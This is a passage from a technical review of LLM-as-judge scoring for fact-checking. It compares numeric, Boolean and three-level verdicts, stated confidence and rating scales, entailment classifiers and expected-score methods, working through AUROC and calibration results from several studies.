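Chen and colleagues also compared scoring models using the same setup, which combined the reference text, quotation, reasoning, a numeric score and repeated sampling. Larger Llama 3 models scored claims better. Size showed no pattern among the SmolLM2 models, and it made some results worse among the Qwen3 models. At the 95% target, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did as well on sufficient correctness as the one with 32 billion on all three datasets.

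That last comparison may be too strict to reveal much, because at a 95% target the filter can remove so many claims that good and mediocre scorers leave similarly few. The labels are another complication, since gpt-5-nano both wrote the original answers and labelled the claims in them. It can make a factual error in an answer and then repeat the error by labelling the claim true, in which case a better scorer loses power for rejecting it.

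Later studies of verdicts also found that size and price are poor guides to a judge's accuracy. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge with 9 billion parameters gave the correct verdict on 186 of 300 claims, while one with 27 billion from the same family was correct on 156. The 95% interval for the difference is 4.7 to 15.3 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Much of the difference arose because the larger judge answered "not enough information" more often, on 151 claims compared with 93. It recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, while the smaller judge recognised 72.

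Such caution might not matter in a conformal filter, which uses only the order of the scores. The 27-billion-parameter judge could give worse verdicts and still rank claims just as well.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models at judging whether cited sources were relevant and supported the claims attached to them. The cost per decision varied by a factor of 49 and didn't predict accuracy. GPT-5-mini, the third-cheapest model, had the best F1 score for source relevance, at 0.908. On factual support, the judges often rejected claims that the sources did support, but they rarely accepted deliberately falsified ones. Paying for a larger judge may therefore reduce an error that is already rare.

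### A small entailment model as the alternative

An entailment model is a small classifier trained to estimate the probability that a reference text supports a claim, without writing anything. Chen and colleagues compared three entailment scores with the language-model scores. On FActScore, the best of the three, which they call the document entailment score, consistently matched or beat the language models. On MATH, the language models had higher power and a higher non-empty rate, perhaps because a classifier can't carry out a calculation.

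The entailment models' success may again be partly due to the filter. Their probabilities can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so ties are rare, whereas a language model's written scores cluster on a few round numbers.

Chen and colleagues report that using an entailment model instead of a language model cuts computation by a factor of more than 100. They estimate that processing 2,000 tokens takes 1.44 × 10¹³ operations with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and 4.9 × 10¹¹ with DeBERTa, the smaller of the two entailment models. The ratio is only about 29 for a single call, but about 147 when the language model is called five times per claim. These estimates also assume a thousand tokens of reasoning, which an entailment model doesn't have to generate, so the saving could be larger in practice.

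Other studies reached different conclusions about accuracy. *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, a workshop paper on the same question, found that language-model scores with a reference text generally had higher power than entailment scores. But entailment scores had the lowest false positive rate when the researchers added invented claims.

Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, report a much larger gap in favour of language models. They tested a DeBERTa model and three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, each with the five most relevant sentences from its source. DeBERTa had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "support", "contradict" and "not enough evidence") of 0.32, and the language models scored between 0.64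 and 0.79.

The rule for reading DeBERTa's output explains much of that gap. The researchers discarded its probability for "neutral", rescaled the other two totals to add up to 1, and chose whichever reached 0.52. The system could therefore answer "not enough evidence", the correct label for half of the claims, only when both rescaled totals were between 0.48 and 0.52. The result shows how a poor decision rule can hurt a classifier, but it is little evidence of how well DeBERTa's probability of support would rank claims. DeBERTa also processed one sentence at a time, while the language models processed all five together.

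An entailment model can also judge the easy claims, leaving the rest to a language model. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tested this on 659 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. The entailment model was right 98.5% of the time when its confidence was above 0.99, but only about 68% of the time when it was between 0.90 and 0.95. Using its verdicts for the 261 claims above 0.99 and sending only the others to a language model saved about 40% of the calls and was slightly more accurate than sending every claim to the language model. On scientific claims, the entailment model was right 90.1% of the time above the same cutoff, so the cutoff needs to be checked for each new kind of text.

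### When the new claims differ from the calibration claims

Chen and colleagues then deliberately violated the assumption behind the filter's guarantee. They had gpt-5-nano rewrite some of the true claims in the test answers as plausible false ones, called distractors. They kept a distractor only if the model judged that it might have made the claim itself. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims and left the calibration answers unchanged.

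The share of answers without a false claim dropped sharply as the number of distractors increased, for all three scoring models tested. This can happen even if the filter lets through only a small share of distractors, because the guarantee applies to whole answers. If an answer has 20 true claims and distractors replace two of them, and each distractor has a 20% chance of passing the filter, 36% of such answers will still contain at least one distractor after filtering.

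Some distractors may be false only by the standard of the reference text. For example, the prompt that generates them uses "Stephen Sauvestre designed the Eiffel Tower" to contradict a passage that credits Gustave Eiffel. The architect Sauvestre did shape the tower's appearance, so a scorer that drew on its own knowledge could reasonably be uncertain whether the claim is false.

The guarantee also failed under a less artificial mismatch. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using Mohri and Hashimoto's claims, which GPT-4 had generated, and applied it to another model's answers. Factuality could then fall below the target, most clearly on MATH. However, people had labelled the GPT-4 claims, so the mismatch may be in the labels as well as the text.

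Adding distractors to the calibration answers restored the factuality guarantee only when there were enough of them. When distractors replaced 25% of the true claims in the test answers, calibrating on answers with 10% replaced still left factuality well below the target. Calibrating on answers with 25% replaced raised the threshold, which brought factuality back up to the target but left far more answers empty.

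## Should the scorer return a number or true/false?

Numeric scores did better than Boolean verdicts in Chen and colleagues' tests, but those tests measured the scores after a filter that handles ties badly. AUROC doesn't use a filter, so it measures more directly how much a scorer loses by answering only true or false.

### What two levels cost in AUROC

Let t be the true positive rate, the share of true claims that the scorer marks true, and let f be the false positive rate, the share of false claims that it marks true. Draw one true claim and one false claim at random. The true claim scores higher only if the scorer accepts it and rejects the false one, which has probability t(1 − f). The two claims tie if the scorer accepts both or rejects both, which has probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f). With half credit for ties,

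AUROC = t(1 − f) + ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)] = (1 + t − f)/2.

This equals the average of t and 1 − f, or balanced accuracy. A scorer that accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones gets 0.8. A scorer that accepts 60% of true claims and no false ones also gets 0.8, although the two would usually suit different purposes.

Giving half credit for ties can greatly change a Boolean scorer's AUROC. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, gives an example with 169 cases in which a yes/no test has an AUROC of 0.604 with half credit and 0.364 without it. Two commands in the statistics program Stata returned these different values for the same data. A fine-grained numeric score has few ties and would hardly change, so dropping the half credit makes a comparison unfair to the Boolean scorer.

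Suppose a numeric scorer gives five true claims 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five false claims 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The true claim scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. If the scorer instead returns only "true" or "false", with a cutoff at 0.5, it accepts four of the five true claims and one of the five false ones. The AUROC falls to (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2, or 0.80, because eight pairs that the numbers ordered correctly are now ties.

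The size of this loss depends on whether the numbers still rank claims correctly within each side of the cut. If A is the AUROC among the accepted claims alone and B is the AUROC among the rejected claims alone, cutting the score lowers the overall AUROC by

tf(A − ½) + (1 − t)(1 − f)(B − ½).

In the example, A and B are both 1 and each term is 0.08. If the numbers on each side of the cut were in random order, A and B would both be ½ and the cut would lose nothing.

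The formula also limits how much numbers can add to AUROC, and they can add the most when the Boolean verdicts are poor. A scorer that accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones has a Boolean AUROC of 0.95, and perfectly ordering the claims within the accepted and rejected groups would add less than 0.05. A lenient scorer that accepts every true claim and 90% of false ones has a Boolean AUROC of only 0.55, but numbers could in principle add 0.45.

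### One judgment read in two ways

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) measured the loss on real judgments. Three open models solved mathematics problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and each then judged whether its own answers were correct. The paper compared the yes/no verdict with the probability that the model gave to "yes" in the same judging pass.

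| Judge and problems | AUROC of the verdict | AUROC of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 |

The losses run from 0.15 to 0.29, which is surprisingly large given that between 68% and 96% of the probabilities lay within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Small differences in probability carried information even among answers with probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

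These results don't show that a good scorer needs hundreds of levels. Qwen's 0.582 on GSM8K means that it said "yes" to correct answers only 16 percentage points more often than to wrong ones, presumably because it said "yes" to almost everything. A stricter cutoff would have helped. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.873 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 0.79 at the best single cutoff. On that assumption, roughly 0.21 of Qwen's 0.29 loss comes from a badly placed cutoff and only 0.08 from having two levels. This split is only a rough guide, because Qwen's real scores are too bunched for the bell curves to fit well.

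These judges assessed whole mathematical answers, and their numeric scores were probabilities that the program read from the model. True/false verdicts on factual claims should lose information in the same way, but a number that the model writes out may contain less information than those probabilities.

### When the extra levels are worth having

A numeric score lets the user choose the threshold for accepting a claim. In the ten-claim example, a threshold of 0.65 keeps four true claims and no false ones, while 0.35 keeps all five true claims and one false one. A threshold of 0.5 is worse than either, because it keeps four true claims and one false one. A publisher of medical advice would presumably choose 0.65, while a tool that sends its output to a human editor might choose 0.35. A Boolean scorer also has a threshold, but the model sets it, and the user can change it only by rewording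 the prompt and testing the result.

The other good reason to return a number is that it can rank claims. Suppose an answer-checking service's Boolean scorer rejects 200 claims, 120 of which are false. If the staff have time to check only 50, they have to choose them at random and will find about 30 false ones. A score that ranks the rejected claims well could raise that to nearly 50.

AUROC is a poor guide to this kind of gain because it gives every review budget the same weight. Gulati and Wunder prove that the share of errors caught, averaged over all budgets from 0% to 100%, is p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC, where p is the share of answers that are wrong. They also trained a small classifier on the judge's internal activations. On Qwen's GSM8K answers, the classifier had a slightly lower AUROC than the judge's probability (0.858 against 0.873), but with a 5% review budget it caught 40% of the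 errors, compared with 31% for the probability.

The extra levels of a numeric score add nothing when the score is used only for one fixed decision. If a program deletes every claim scored below 0.5 and never uses the score again, a scorer that returned the same verdicts as true or false would work just as well. For such cases, Muschelli suggests a fairer comparison, between the true and false positive rates of the numeric score at its best threshold and those of the Boolean score. The threshold should be chosen using different claims from those in the comparison, or the numeric scorer gets an unfair advantage.

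Finding that threshold requires labelled claims. Without them, a user who sets it at 0.5 is relying on the model to use the scale correctly, which is no safer than relying on it to use the word "true" correctly.

### A stated confidence has few levels

Many providers hide the model's probabilities, and the obvious alternative is to ask the model for a number. This worked poorly in early tests. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* (Fu, Laskar and colleagues, 2023) asked three models to rate the faithfulness of news summaries from 1 to 5. After adjustment for differences between datasets and summarising systems, the linear correlations with human judgments of factual errors were −0.09 for PaLM-2, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and 0.09 for GPT-4. The prompt forbade any explanation and contained only one worked example, which scored 5. A five-point scale evidently doesn't help if the model can't use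 it properly, though these models are several generations old.

Sun and colleagues got much better results with newer models. They tested them on BoolQ (1,000 yes/no questions about a passage), MNLI (1,000 cases of whether one sentence follows from another) and PubMedQA (890 yes/no questions about biomedical research). They dropped two model-dataset pairs because the models returned too many malformed replies, which left 25. MNLI and BoolQ resemble checking a claim against a text, so these findings probably transfer to factual claims better than most findings do.

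Each model gave an answer and its confidence in that answer, at temperature 0. This confidence is not yet a usable score. A model that answers "false" with confidence 0.95 is saying that the claim is almost certainly false, so the claim should score 0.05. If c is the stated confidence, the conversion is

score = c if the answer is "true", and 1 − c if the answer is "false".

When a model gives a verdict and its confidence in that verdict, the confidence must be subtracted from 1 for each "false" verdict to get the probability that the claim is true. Without this conversion, a good scorer can rank claims badly. Suppose a model correctly answers "true" for two claims, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and correctly answers "false" for two others, with confidence 0.95 and 0.7. Ranked by raw confidence, the true claim scores higher in only one of the four true-false pairs, for an AUROC of 0.25. After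 conversion, the false claims score 0.05 and 0.3, and the AUROC is 1. Sun and colleagues argue that this confusion explains some of the bad reputation of stated confidence. A prompt that asks directly for the probability that the claim is true avoids the problem if the model follows it.

The converted scores ranked cases well, but each pair had only 1 to 13 usable levels. GPT-4o-mini gave four different scores on MNLI, which make two levels when a sure "no" counts the same as a sure "yes". An operator who wants to automate the most confident 70% of cases will usually find no threshold that selects 70%. Asking for three decimal places didn't solve this, and it worsened the ranking in all six pairs where the researchers tried it.

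Their ranking measure, which averaged 0.80, is a normalised area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). The curve plots precision (the share of accepted cases that are positive) against recall (the share of all positives that are accepted) as the threshold falls.

The average of 0.80 is probably too high. GPT-5-nano gave every BoolQ case the same confidence and got 62.3% of them right, which is about the share of positive cases, so it seems to have given the same answer every time. A constant score can't rank cases, yet its PR-AUC was 0.812. This is the midpoint between 0.623 and 1, which results from drawing a straight line across a single tie containing every case. The model's figures on the other two datasets fit the same pattern. On the normalised scale, a constant score therefore gets about 0.5 instead of 0, and coarse scores in general gain some advantage over finer ones.

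### Ten queries instead of one

Sun and colleagues then tried to create more levels by asking ten questions about each case. In one version, these were sub-questions, such as whether the two sentences share many words or whether one contains a negation that changes the meaning. In the other, they were paraphrases of the original question. A logistic regression trained on labelled cases combined the ten replies into one score.

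The sub-questions raised the median number of levels from 6 to 228 and cut the median share of cases at the most common level from 58% to 3%. Their effect on ranking was mixed. They beat the single stated confidence in 4 of the 25 pairs and the paraphrases in 9.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Levels, one query | PR-AUC, one query | Ten sub-questions | Ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
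| Llama-3.1-8B, MNLI | 66.0% | 3 | 0.799 | 0.905 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MNLI | 77.0% | 7 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.956 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 85.4% | 10 | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ | 90.3% | 7 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.971 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MNLI | 91.0% | 6 | 0.973 | 0.969 | 0.980 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, BoolQ | 93.0% | 6 | 0.976 | 0.772 | 0.961 |

The researchers say that combining queries helps weak models and can harm strong ones, but the correlation between a model's accuracy and its gain from paraphrases was −0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. The model-dataset pairs also aren't independent, because they share models and datasets. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain in the study on one dataset but a large loss on another. GPT-4o-mini gained on BoolQ even though it was already 90% accurate there.

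Some of the harm may come from the way PR-AUC treats ties. For example, if 65% of cases are positive, a yes/no score that finds 93% of the positives with 95% precision has a PR-AUC of 0.963 with straight lines drawn across the ties, but 0.929 with a stepped curve. Straight lines don't raise the PR-AUC of a finer score in this way, so it could rank cases slightly better and still have a PR-AUC one or two hundredths lower. GPT-4.1-mini's fall from 0.976 to 0.772 is far too large to be explained by ties. The same model still scored 0.961 with paraphrases, so the sub-questions probably caused the fall.

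The method of combining the replies mattered as much as the queries. Plain averaging of the MNLI sub-questions gave a PR-AUC of 0.462, worse than a random score, because some sub-questions pointed towards "follows" and others towards "doesn't follow". The regression learned the right sign for each sub-question and reached 0.912. But it needs labelled cases, and anyone who has those could first check whether six levels are enough. The single stated confidence gave a better trade-off between errors and the share of cases automated in 12 pairs, and the sub-questions, after recalibration, gave a better one in 10.

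### The case for true/false

Practitioners often prefer Boolean verdicts. In *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation*, Wu describes how Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, grades its support chatbot's conversations. A language model marks each conversation true or false on a list of criteria, including factual correctness, and a program adds up the marks. Wu reports that in the company's experiments, true/false marks were more consistent than scores from 1 to 10, matched human judgment more closely and needed less work on prompts. Wu gives no figures for the comparison.

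The claim about consistency is hard to assess without them, because graders choosing at random would agree half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten.

When a scorer is rerun, Boolean scoring removes the noise from easy claims but magnifies it for borderline ones. Suppose the model has an underlying degree of support for each claim, rerunning it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and it answers "true" above 0.5. A claim at 0.7 will get the same verdict almost every time, though its numeric score would vary. A claim at exactly 0.5 will get opposite verdicts in half of all pairs of runs, and each change moves the score from one end of the scale to the other.

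A better argument for true/false is that it is simpler. A grader and a prompt writer can understand "Does the passage support this claim?" in the same way, whereas scoring support out of 10 requires the prompt writer to define every grade. At Instacart, people rated a sample of conversations on the same true/false criteria as the model, and the team used the mismatches to rewrite the criteria. Somebody can read and settle each of these mismatches, but it is less clear what to do when the model gives a 6 and a person gives a 7.

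True/false labels are probably easier for human annotators, but the scorer can still return a number, because AUROC, conformal filtering and threshold selection all compare scores with true/false labels.

Instacart's total is still a number, since ten Boolean criteria give eleven possible totals. This works for a conversation, which can be accurate, polite and long-winded at once. A single factual claim has fewer parts to check, though a scorer could check the person, the date and the quantity separately. A yes on each would count in favor of the claim, so adding up the answers wouldn't run into the conflict that spoiled plain averaging on MNLI.

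### Adding a third verdict

A third option such as "uncertain" is a compromise between the two formats, and three levels can be enough if the scorer uses them well. In the ten-claim example, suppose the scorer answers "uncertain" for the claims at 0.4 and 0.6, and the program records each as ½. The four remaining true claims score higher than all five false ones, the uncertain true claim scores higher than four false ones, and the two uncertain claims tie. Counting the tie as half, that makes 24.5 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.98. This is higher than with the original numbers because the one pair in the wrong order is now a tie.

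The middle label can mean that the model doesn't know, or that the reference text doesn't contain the answer. The right score depends on what the scorer is asked to judge. If it is judging whether the claim is true, ½ is reasonable when the text doesn't contain the answer. If it is judging whether the text supports the claim, the same claim should score 0, as a contradicted claim does.

A language model can have difficulty distinguishing claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had a language model check summaries of hospital stays against patients' records and label each claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". In the paper's illustration, the model chose "not addressed" for a claim about vomiting and "not supported" for a claim about a history of cardiomyopathy, in both cases because the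 retrieved records didn't mention the condition.

Clinicians had trouble with the same labels. Three of them judged each of 13,290 statements, and they agreed 88.5% of the time on short claims from summaries written by a model. Agreement was 34% where at least one had chosen "not supported" and 31% where at least one had chosen "not addressed". Selecting statements by a rare label automatically lowers these figures, because one dissenter is enough to include a statement. But a two-to-one split gives an agreement of 33%, so unanimous negative verdicts can't have been common. For summaries written by people, merging the two negative labels raised agreement by 10–15%. Some of that gain is also automatic, because merging labels can never create a disagreement.

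A middle option also lets a model avoid choosing between true and false, as the 27-billion-parameter fact-checking judge did when it overused "not enough information". In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that judges differ widely in how often they use the middle option. Six models graded the tool calls of AI agents as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the share of 0.5 grades reached 28.2%. When the researchers reduced the grades to two levels by counting every 0.5 as correct, the new ranking of the judges was almost uncorrelated with the old one (a rank correlation of 0.03). That figure is imprecise because there were only six judges, and counting 0.5 as correct most affects the judges that use it most. Verma and colleagues recommend keeping all three levels.

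It is still unclear whether a third verdict helps a judge tell true claims from false ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) had models mark answers to six sets of questions as "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", scored as 1, 0 and ½. For Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers to SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the better of two judges had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for the best method that compared repeated answers to the same question. On four of the six sets, removing answers with low judge scores hardly improved accuracy. The judges were Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5, and the study didn't test a Boolean or numeric prompt for comparison, so the poor results may be due to the models rather than the three labels. The *UQLM* package now includes prompts for two levels, three levels, five levels and a continuous score, but Bouchard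 and colleagues don't compare the results from these prompts.

A team that is unsure which format it needs can have the judge choose from three verdicts and store its choice unchanged. A program can merge two of the verdicts later, but separating claims that share a verdict requires scoring them all again.

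## Which numeric scale should be used, and how should the score be read off?

A prompt can ask for a score from 0 to 1, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The choice looks harmless, because a program can convert any of these scales to 100 points:

converted score = 100 × (s − lowest)/(highest − lowest),

where s is the score that the model wrote. A 4 on a 0–5 scale becomes 80, and so does a 0.8 on a 0–1 scale. But the conversion is only safe if the model would choose the same relative position on both scales, and often it doesn't.

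### The same answers on thirteen scales

Kim and colleagues compared thirteen scales, some ordinary and some deliberately odd, such as −3.7 to 8.9. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and then graded its own answers on every scale. The grading prompts differed only in the scale's two endpoints. The researchers converted the scores to a 100-point scale and counted how many differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points.

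Averaged over the other twelve scales, 14.2% of the scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. The unusual scales raise this average, and most of the ordinary ones moved fewer scores than that. The last column gives the mean score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. On the 0–5 scale, that mean was 97.4.

| Scale | Moved more than 10 points from the 0–5 score | Mean on Arena-Hard |
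|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 93.3 |
| 0 to 50 | 10.0% | 94.8 |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% | 93.9 |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 93.3 |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 94.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 88.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 89.9 |

Some of this movement probably has nothing to do with the scale. Kim and colleagues don't report how many scores moved when GPT-5-mini graded the same answer twice on the same scale, and a judge can give the same answer different scores even at temperature 0. Rounding also contributes, because whole numbers on a 0–5 scale are 20 points apart. An answer that deserves 90 has to move by 10 points, and any further difference takes it over the limit.

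With two more benchmarks added, the average was 11.8% for tasks with checkable answers (mathematics, science and programming) and 19.9% for more open-ended tasks. The two groups overlap, since Arena-Hard is in the open-ended group but changed less than three of the four checkable benchmarks. Checking a claim against a text is closer to the checkable tasks, so 11.8% is probably the better guide, though the study didn't score single claims.

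Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when six models scored text on three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100). Each model's agreement with itself across the scales (intraclass correlation) averaged 0.949 for judging whether text was toxic but only 0.740 for judging the open-ended answers in MT-Bench. The models ran at temperature 1, so sampling noise accounts for part of the disagreement here too.

Changing the scale matters little if the scores are used only to rank systems. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade eight models on six of the scales, and the models' average scores put them in the same order every time. The scale matters much more with a fixed threshold, because a cutoff of 8 out of 10 may keep a different set of claims than a cutoff of 0.8 out of 1.

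### Good ranking does not guarantee steady scores

Kim and colleagues compared the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales across 17 judges, including Gemma-3-4B, whose scores changed greatly with the scale. The judges graded GPT-5-mini's answers to 448 science questions and 120 competition mathematics problems. The table gives each judge's AUROC and the share of its scores that moved by more than 10 points.

| AUROC | Judges, with the share of scores that moved |
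|---|---|
| 0.93 | GPT-5.4 (13%), GPT-OSS-120B (17%), MiniMax-M3 (18%) |
| 0.90–0.92 | Qwen3.7-Plus (5%), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (14%), GPT-5-mini (23%), GPT-4o-mini (25%), Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (39%), GPT-OSS-20B (51%) |
| 0.88–0.89 | Gemma-3-27B (52%), Gemma-3-12B (73%), Gemma-3-4B (88%), Llama-3.1-70B (94%) |
| 0.84–0.85 | Qwen3-8B (16%), Qwen3-14B (20%), Qwen3-32B (21%) |
| 0.70 | Llama-3.1-8B (99%) |

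Judges with a higher AUROC tended to have steadier scores, but the rank correlation was only about 0.5. The model family seems to matter at least as much, since all four Qwen models had fairly steady scores and none of the Llama or Gemma models did.

These AUROCs are high partly because the grading prompt included the official answer where one was available. Because the researchers give one AUROC per judge, not one per scale, their results show how much scores change with the scale, but not which scale best separates right answers from wrong ones.

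### Scores cluster at round numbers and near the top

The unusual scales help to explain why the scores moved. When Kim and colleagues asked for a score between 6.2 and 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of the answers 7.0. That score presumably stood for nearly full marks, but it converts to only 80 on a 0–100 scale. After conversion, 81.5% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given directly on a 0–100 scale.

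Defining the endpoints in the prompt fixed much of the problem for mathematics. With instructions to give 7.2 to a fully correct answer and 6.2 to a completely incorrect one, the share of scores that moved more than 10 points from the 0–5 score fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on the MATH problems. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because few open-ended answers are clearly "fully correct". Factual claims are more like the mathematics problems in this respect, so a scoring prompt should probably define both endpoints.

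In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that models' confidence scores clustered heavily on an ordinary 0–100 scale. Six models answered questions from GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. After each answer, the model stated its confidence in that answer as a whole number. Each model's three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

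The confidence scores that the models gave most often were also too high. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, on 42% of the questions, and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

Between 89% and 97% of the confidence scores were multiples of five. Dai and Wang then asked for a number from 0 to 73, where only 15 of the 74 values are multiples of five. The models still chose one of those 15 between 71% and 83% of the time. The researchers suspect that models favour these numbers because they are common in training text. In two open models, the tokens for multiples of five received most of the probability. This shows that the preference exists before the model outputs a number, but it doesn't show where the preference came from.

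Scores cluster near the top of the scale, so the midpoint is a poor threshold. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) examined the confidence that 33 models stated on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. The median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of its questions. With a cutoff at 50, 24 of the models failed the paper's test for a usable signal, because nearly all their errors counted as confident, as did their correct answers. With a cutoff between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 of the 33 passed.

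Confidence scores near the top of the scale still carried some information. The average AUROC was 0.697, so a correct answer usually had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, though often by only a few points. Some models' scores carried almost no information. Gemma 3 1B gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions, and its AUROC was 0.498, which is no better than guessing.

Both studies concern a model's confidence in its own answers. A model that checks someone else's claim against a text may give less inflated scores, but they would presumably still cluster at round numbers. A user can check for this clustering by plotting the scores of a few hundred claims before choosing a threshold.

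### Why one study recommends 0–5 and another 0–20

Li and colleagues recommend a 0–5 scale. Twelve student raters and six models rated the same 150 items on three scales, and the two groups' averages agreed best on 0–5. Dai and Wang recommend 0–20, because stated confidence separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones better on that scale than on four others. The table averages their results over seven models (the original six plus Llama-3-8B).

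| Scale | Agreement with people (Li and colleagues, ICC) | Separation of right from wrong answers (Dai and Wang, mean M-ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | not tested | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | not tested | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.76 |

The 0–5 scale came first in Li and colleagues' study and last in Dai and Wang's, but the two studies used it differently. Li and colleagues allowed fractions such as 3.7, so raters could make much finer distinctions. Dai and Wang allowed only whole numbers, which left six levels. Their result suggests that six levels are too few for stated confidence. Li and colleagues' result concerns the range of the numbers and doesn't show how many levels a scale needs.

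The studies also used different measures. The intraclass correlation is high when a model gives the same scores as people, and it falls if the model consistently scores higher than they do, even if its ranking is perfect. In Li and colleagues' study, the students changed scale too, so a low correlation may be due to their scores rather than the model's. The students agreed with each other least on the 0–10 scale, while the models agreed with each other slightly more on that scale than on the others.

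The gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is too small to favor either scale. With 150 items, a correlation of 0.853 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.89. The best scale also varied by task, with 0–100 best for judging how similar two sentences are and 0–10 best for MT-Bench. For TruthfulQA, the closest of the six tasks to judging factual claims, agreement was 0.57 on 0–5, 0.40 on 0–10 and 0.48 on 0–100, but these figures come from only 25 items.

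Dai and Wang's measure needs more explanation. They divided the confidences into high and low at a cutoff, and computed

d = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the share of correct answers with high confidence, F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If a model is highly confident on 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, d is 0.84 + 0.25, or 1.09. The M-ratio divides this separation by a second one that is meant to represent all the information available to the model, so a ratio of 1 means that the stated confidence loses nothing.

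The 0–20 scale had the best M-ratio for all seven models, which is unlikely to be luck. But the cutoffs for high confidence were at 0.9 and 0.95 of the scale, among the values the models gave most often. On 0–100, a confidence of 95 counts as high at the first cutoff and low at the second. On 0–5 and 0–10, only the maximum counts as high at either cutoff. The 0–20 scale may have done best partly because the cutoffs suited it better. Comparing the scales by AUROC, which uses no cutoff, would avoid this problem.

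The calibration results have a similar weakness. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's expected calibration error fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on 0–20 when the researchers grouped the scores into bands of equal width. When they used bands with equal numbers of scores, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Most of the apparent improvement came from how clustered scores fill the equal-width bands.

The evidence gives a reason to avoid a whole-number 0–5 scale when the scores have to rank claims, and a weaker reason to prefer 0–20 to 0–100, but it doesn't identify a best scale for factual claims. Changing the scale after choosing a threshold is more clearly a mistake than choosing 0–10 over 0–20.

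### The expected score

A scorer usually reports the single number that the model printed. The model also gave probabilities to the other numbers it might have printed, and a program that can see them can average over all the possible scores:

expected score = Σ v × p(v) / Σ p(v), summed over every permitted score v,

where p(v) is the probability of the token for score v.

Suppose a model scores two claims out of 10, and only 7, 8 and 9 have any real probability.

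| | p(7) | p(8) | p(9) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.7 + 4.8 + 2.7 = 8.20 |
| Claim B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 8 | 2.8 + 4.4 + 0.45 = 7.65 |

Under greedy decoding, the model prints 8 for both claims, so no threshold can separate them. A's expected score is higher than B's, however. Expected scores can take almost any value, so they also remove most of the ties that clustering creates.

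The idea became popular through *G-Eval*, a method for grading generated text that Liu, Iter and colleagues published in 2023. A model first writes out the steps for an evaluation, such as judging a summary's coherence. It then grades the text from 1 to 5, and a program computes the expected score. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), G-Eval agreed with human judgments better than direct prompting did. This comparison doesn't show how much the averaging helped, because G-Eval also adds the written steps. The guide's last step divides the expected score by 5, so the lowest grade becomes 0.2 rather than 0.

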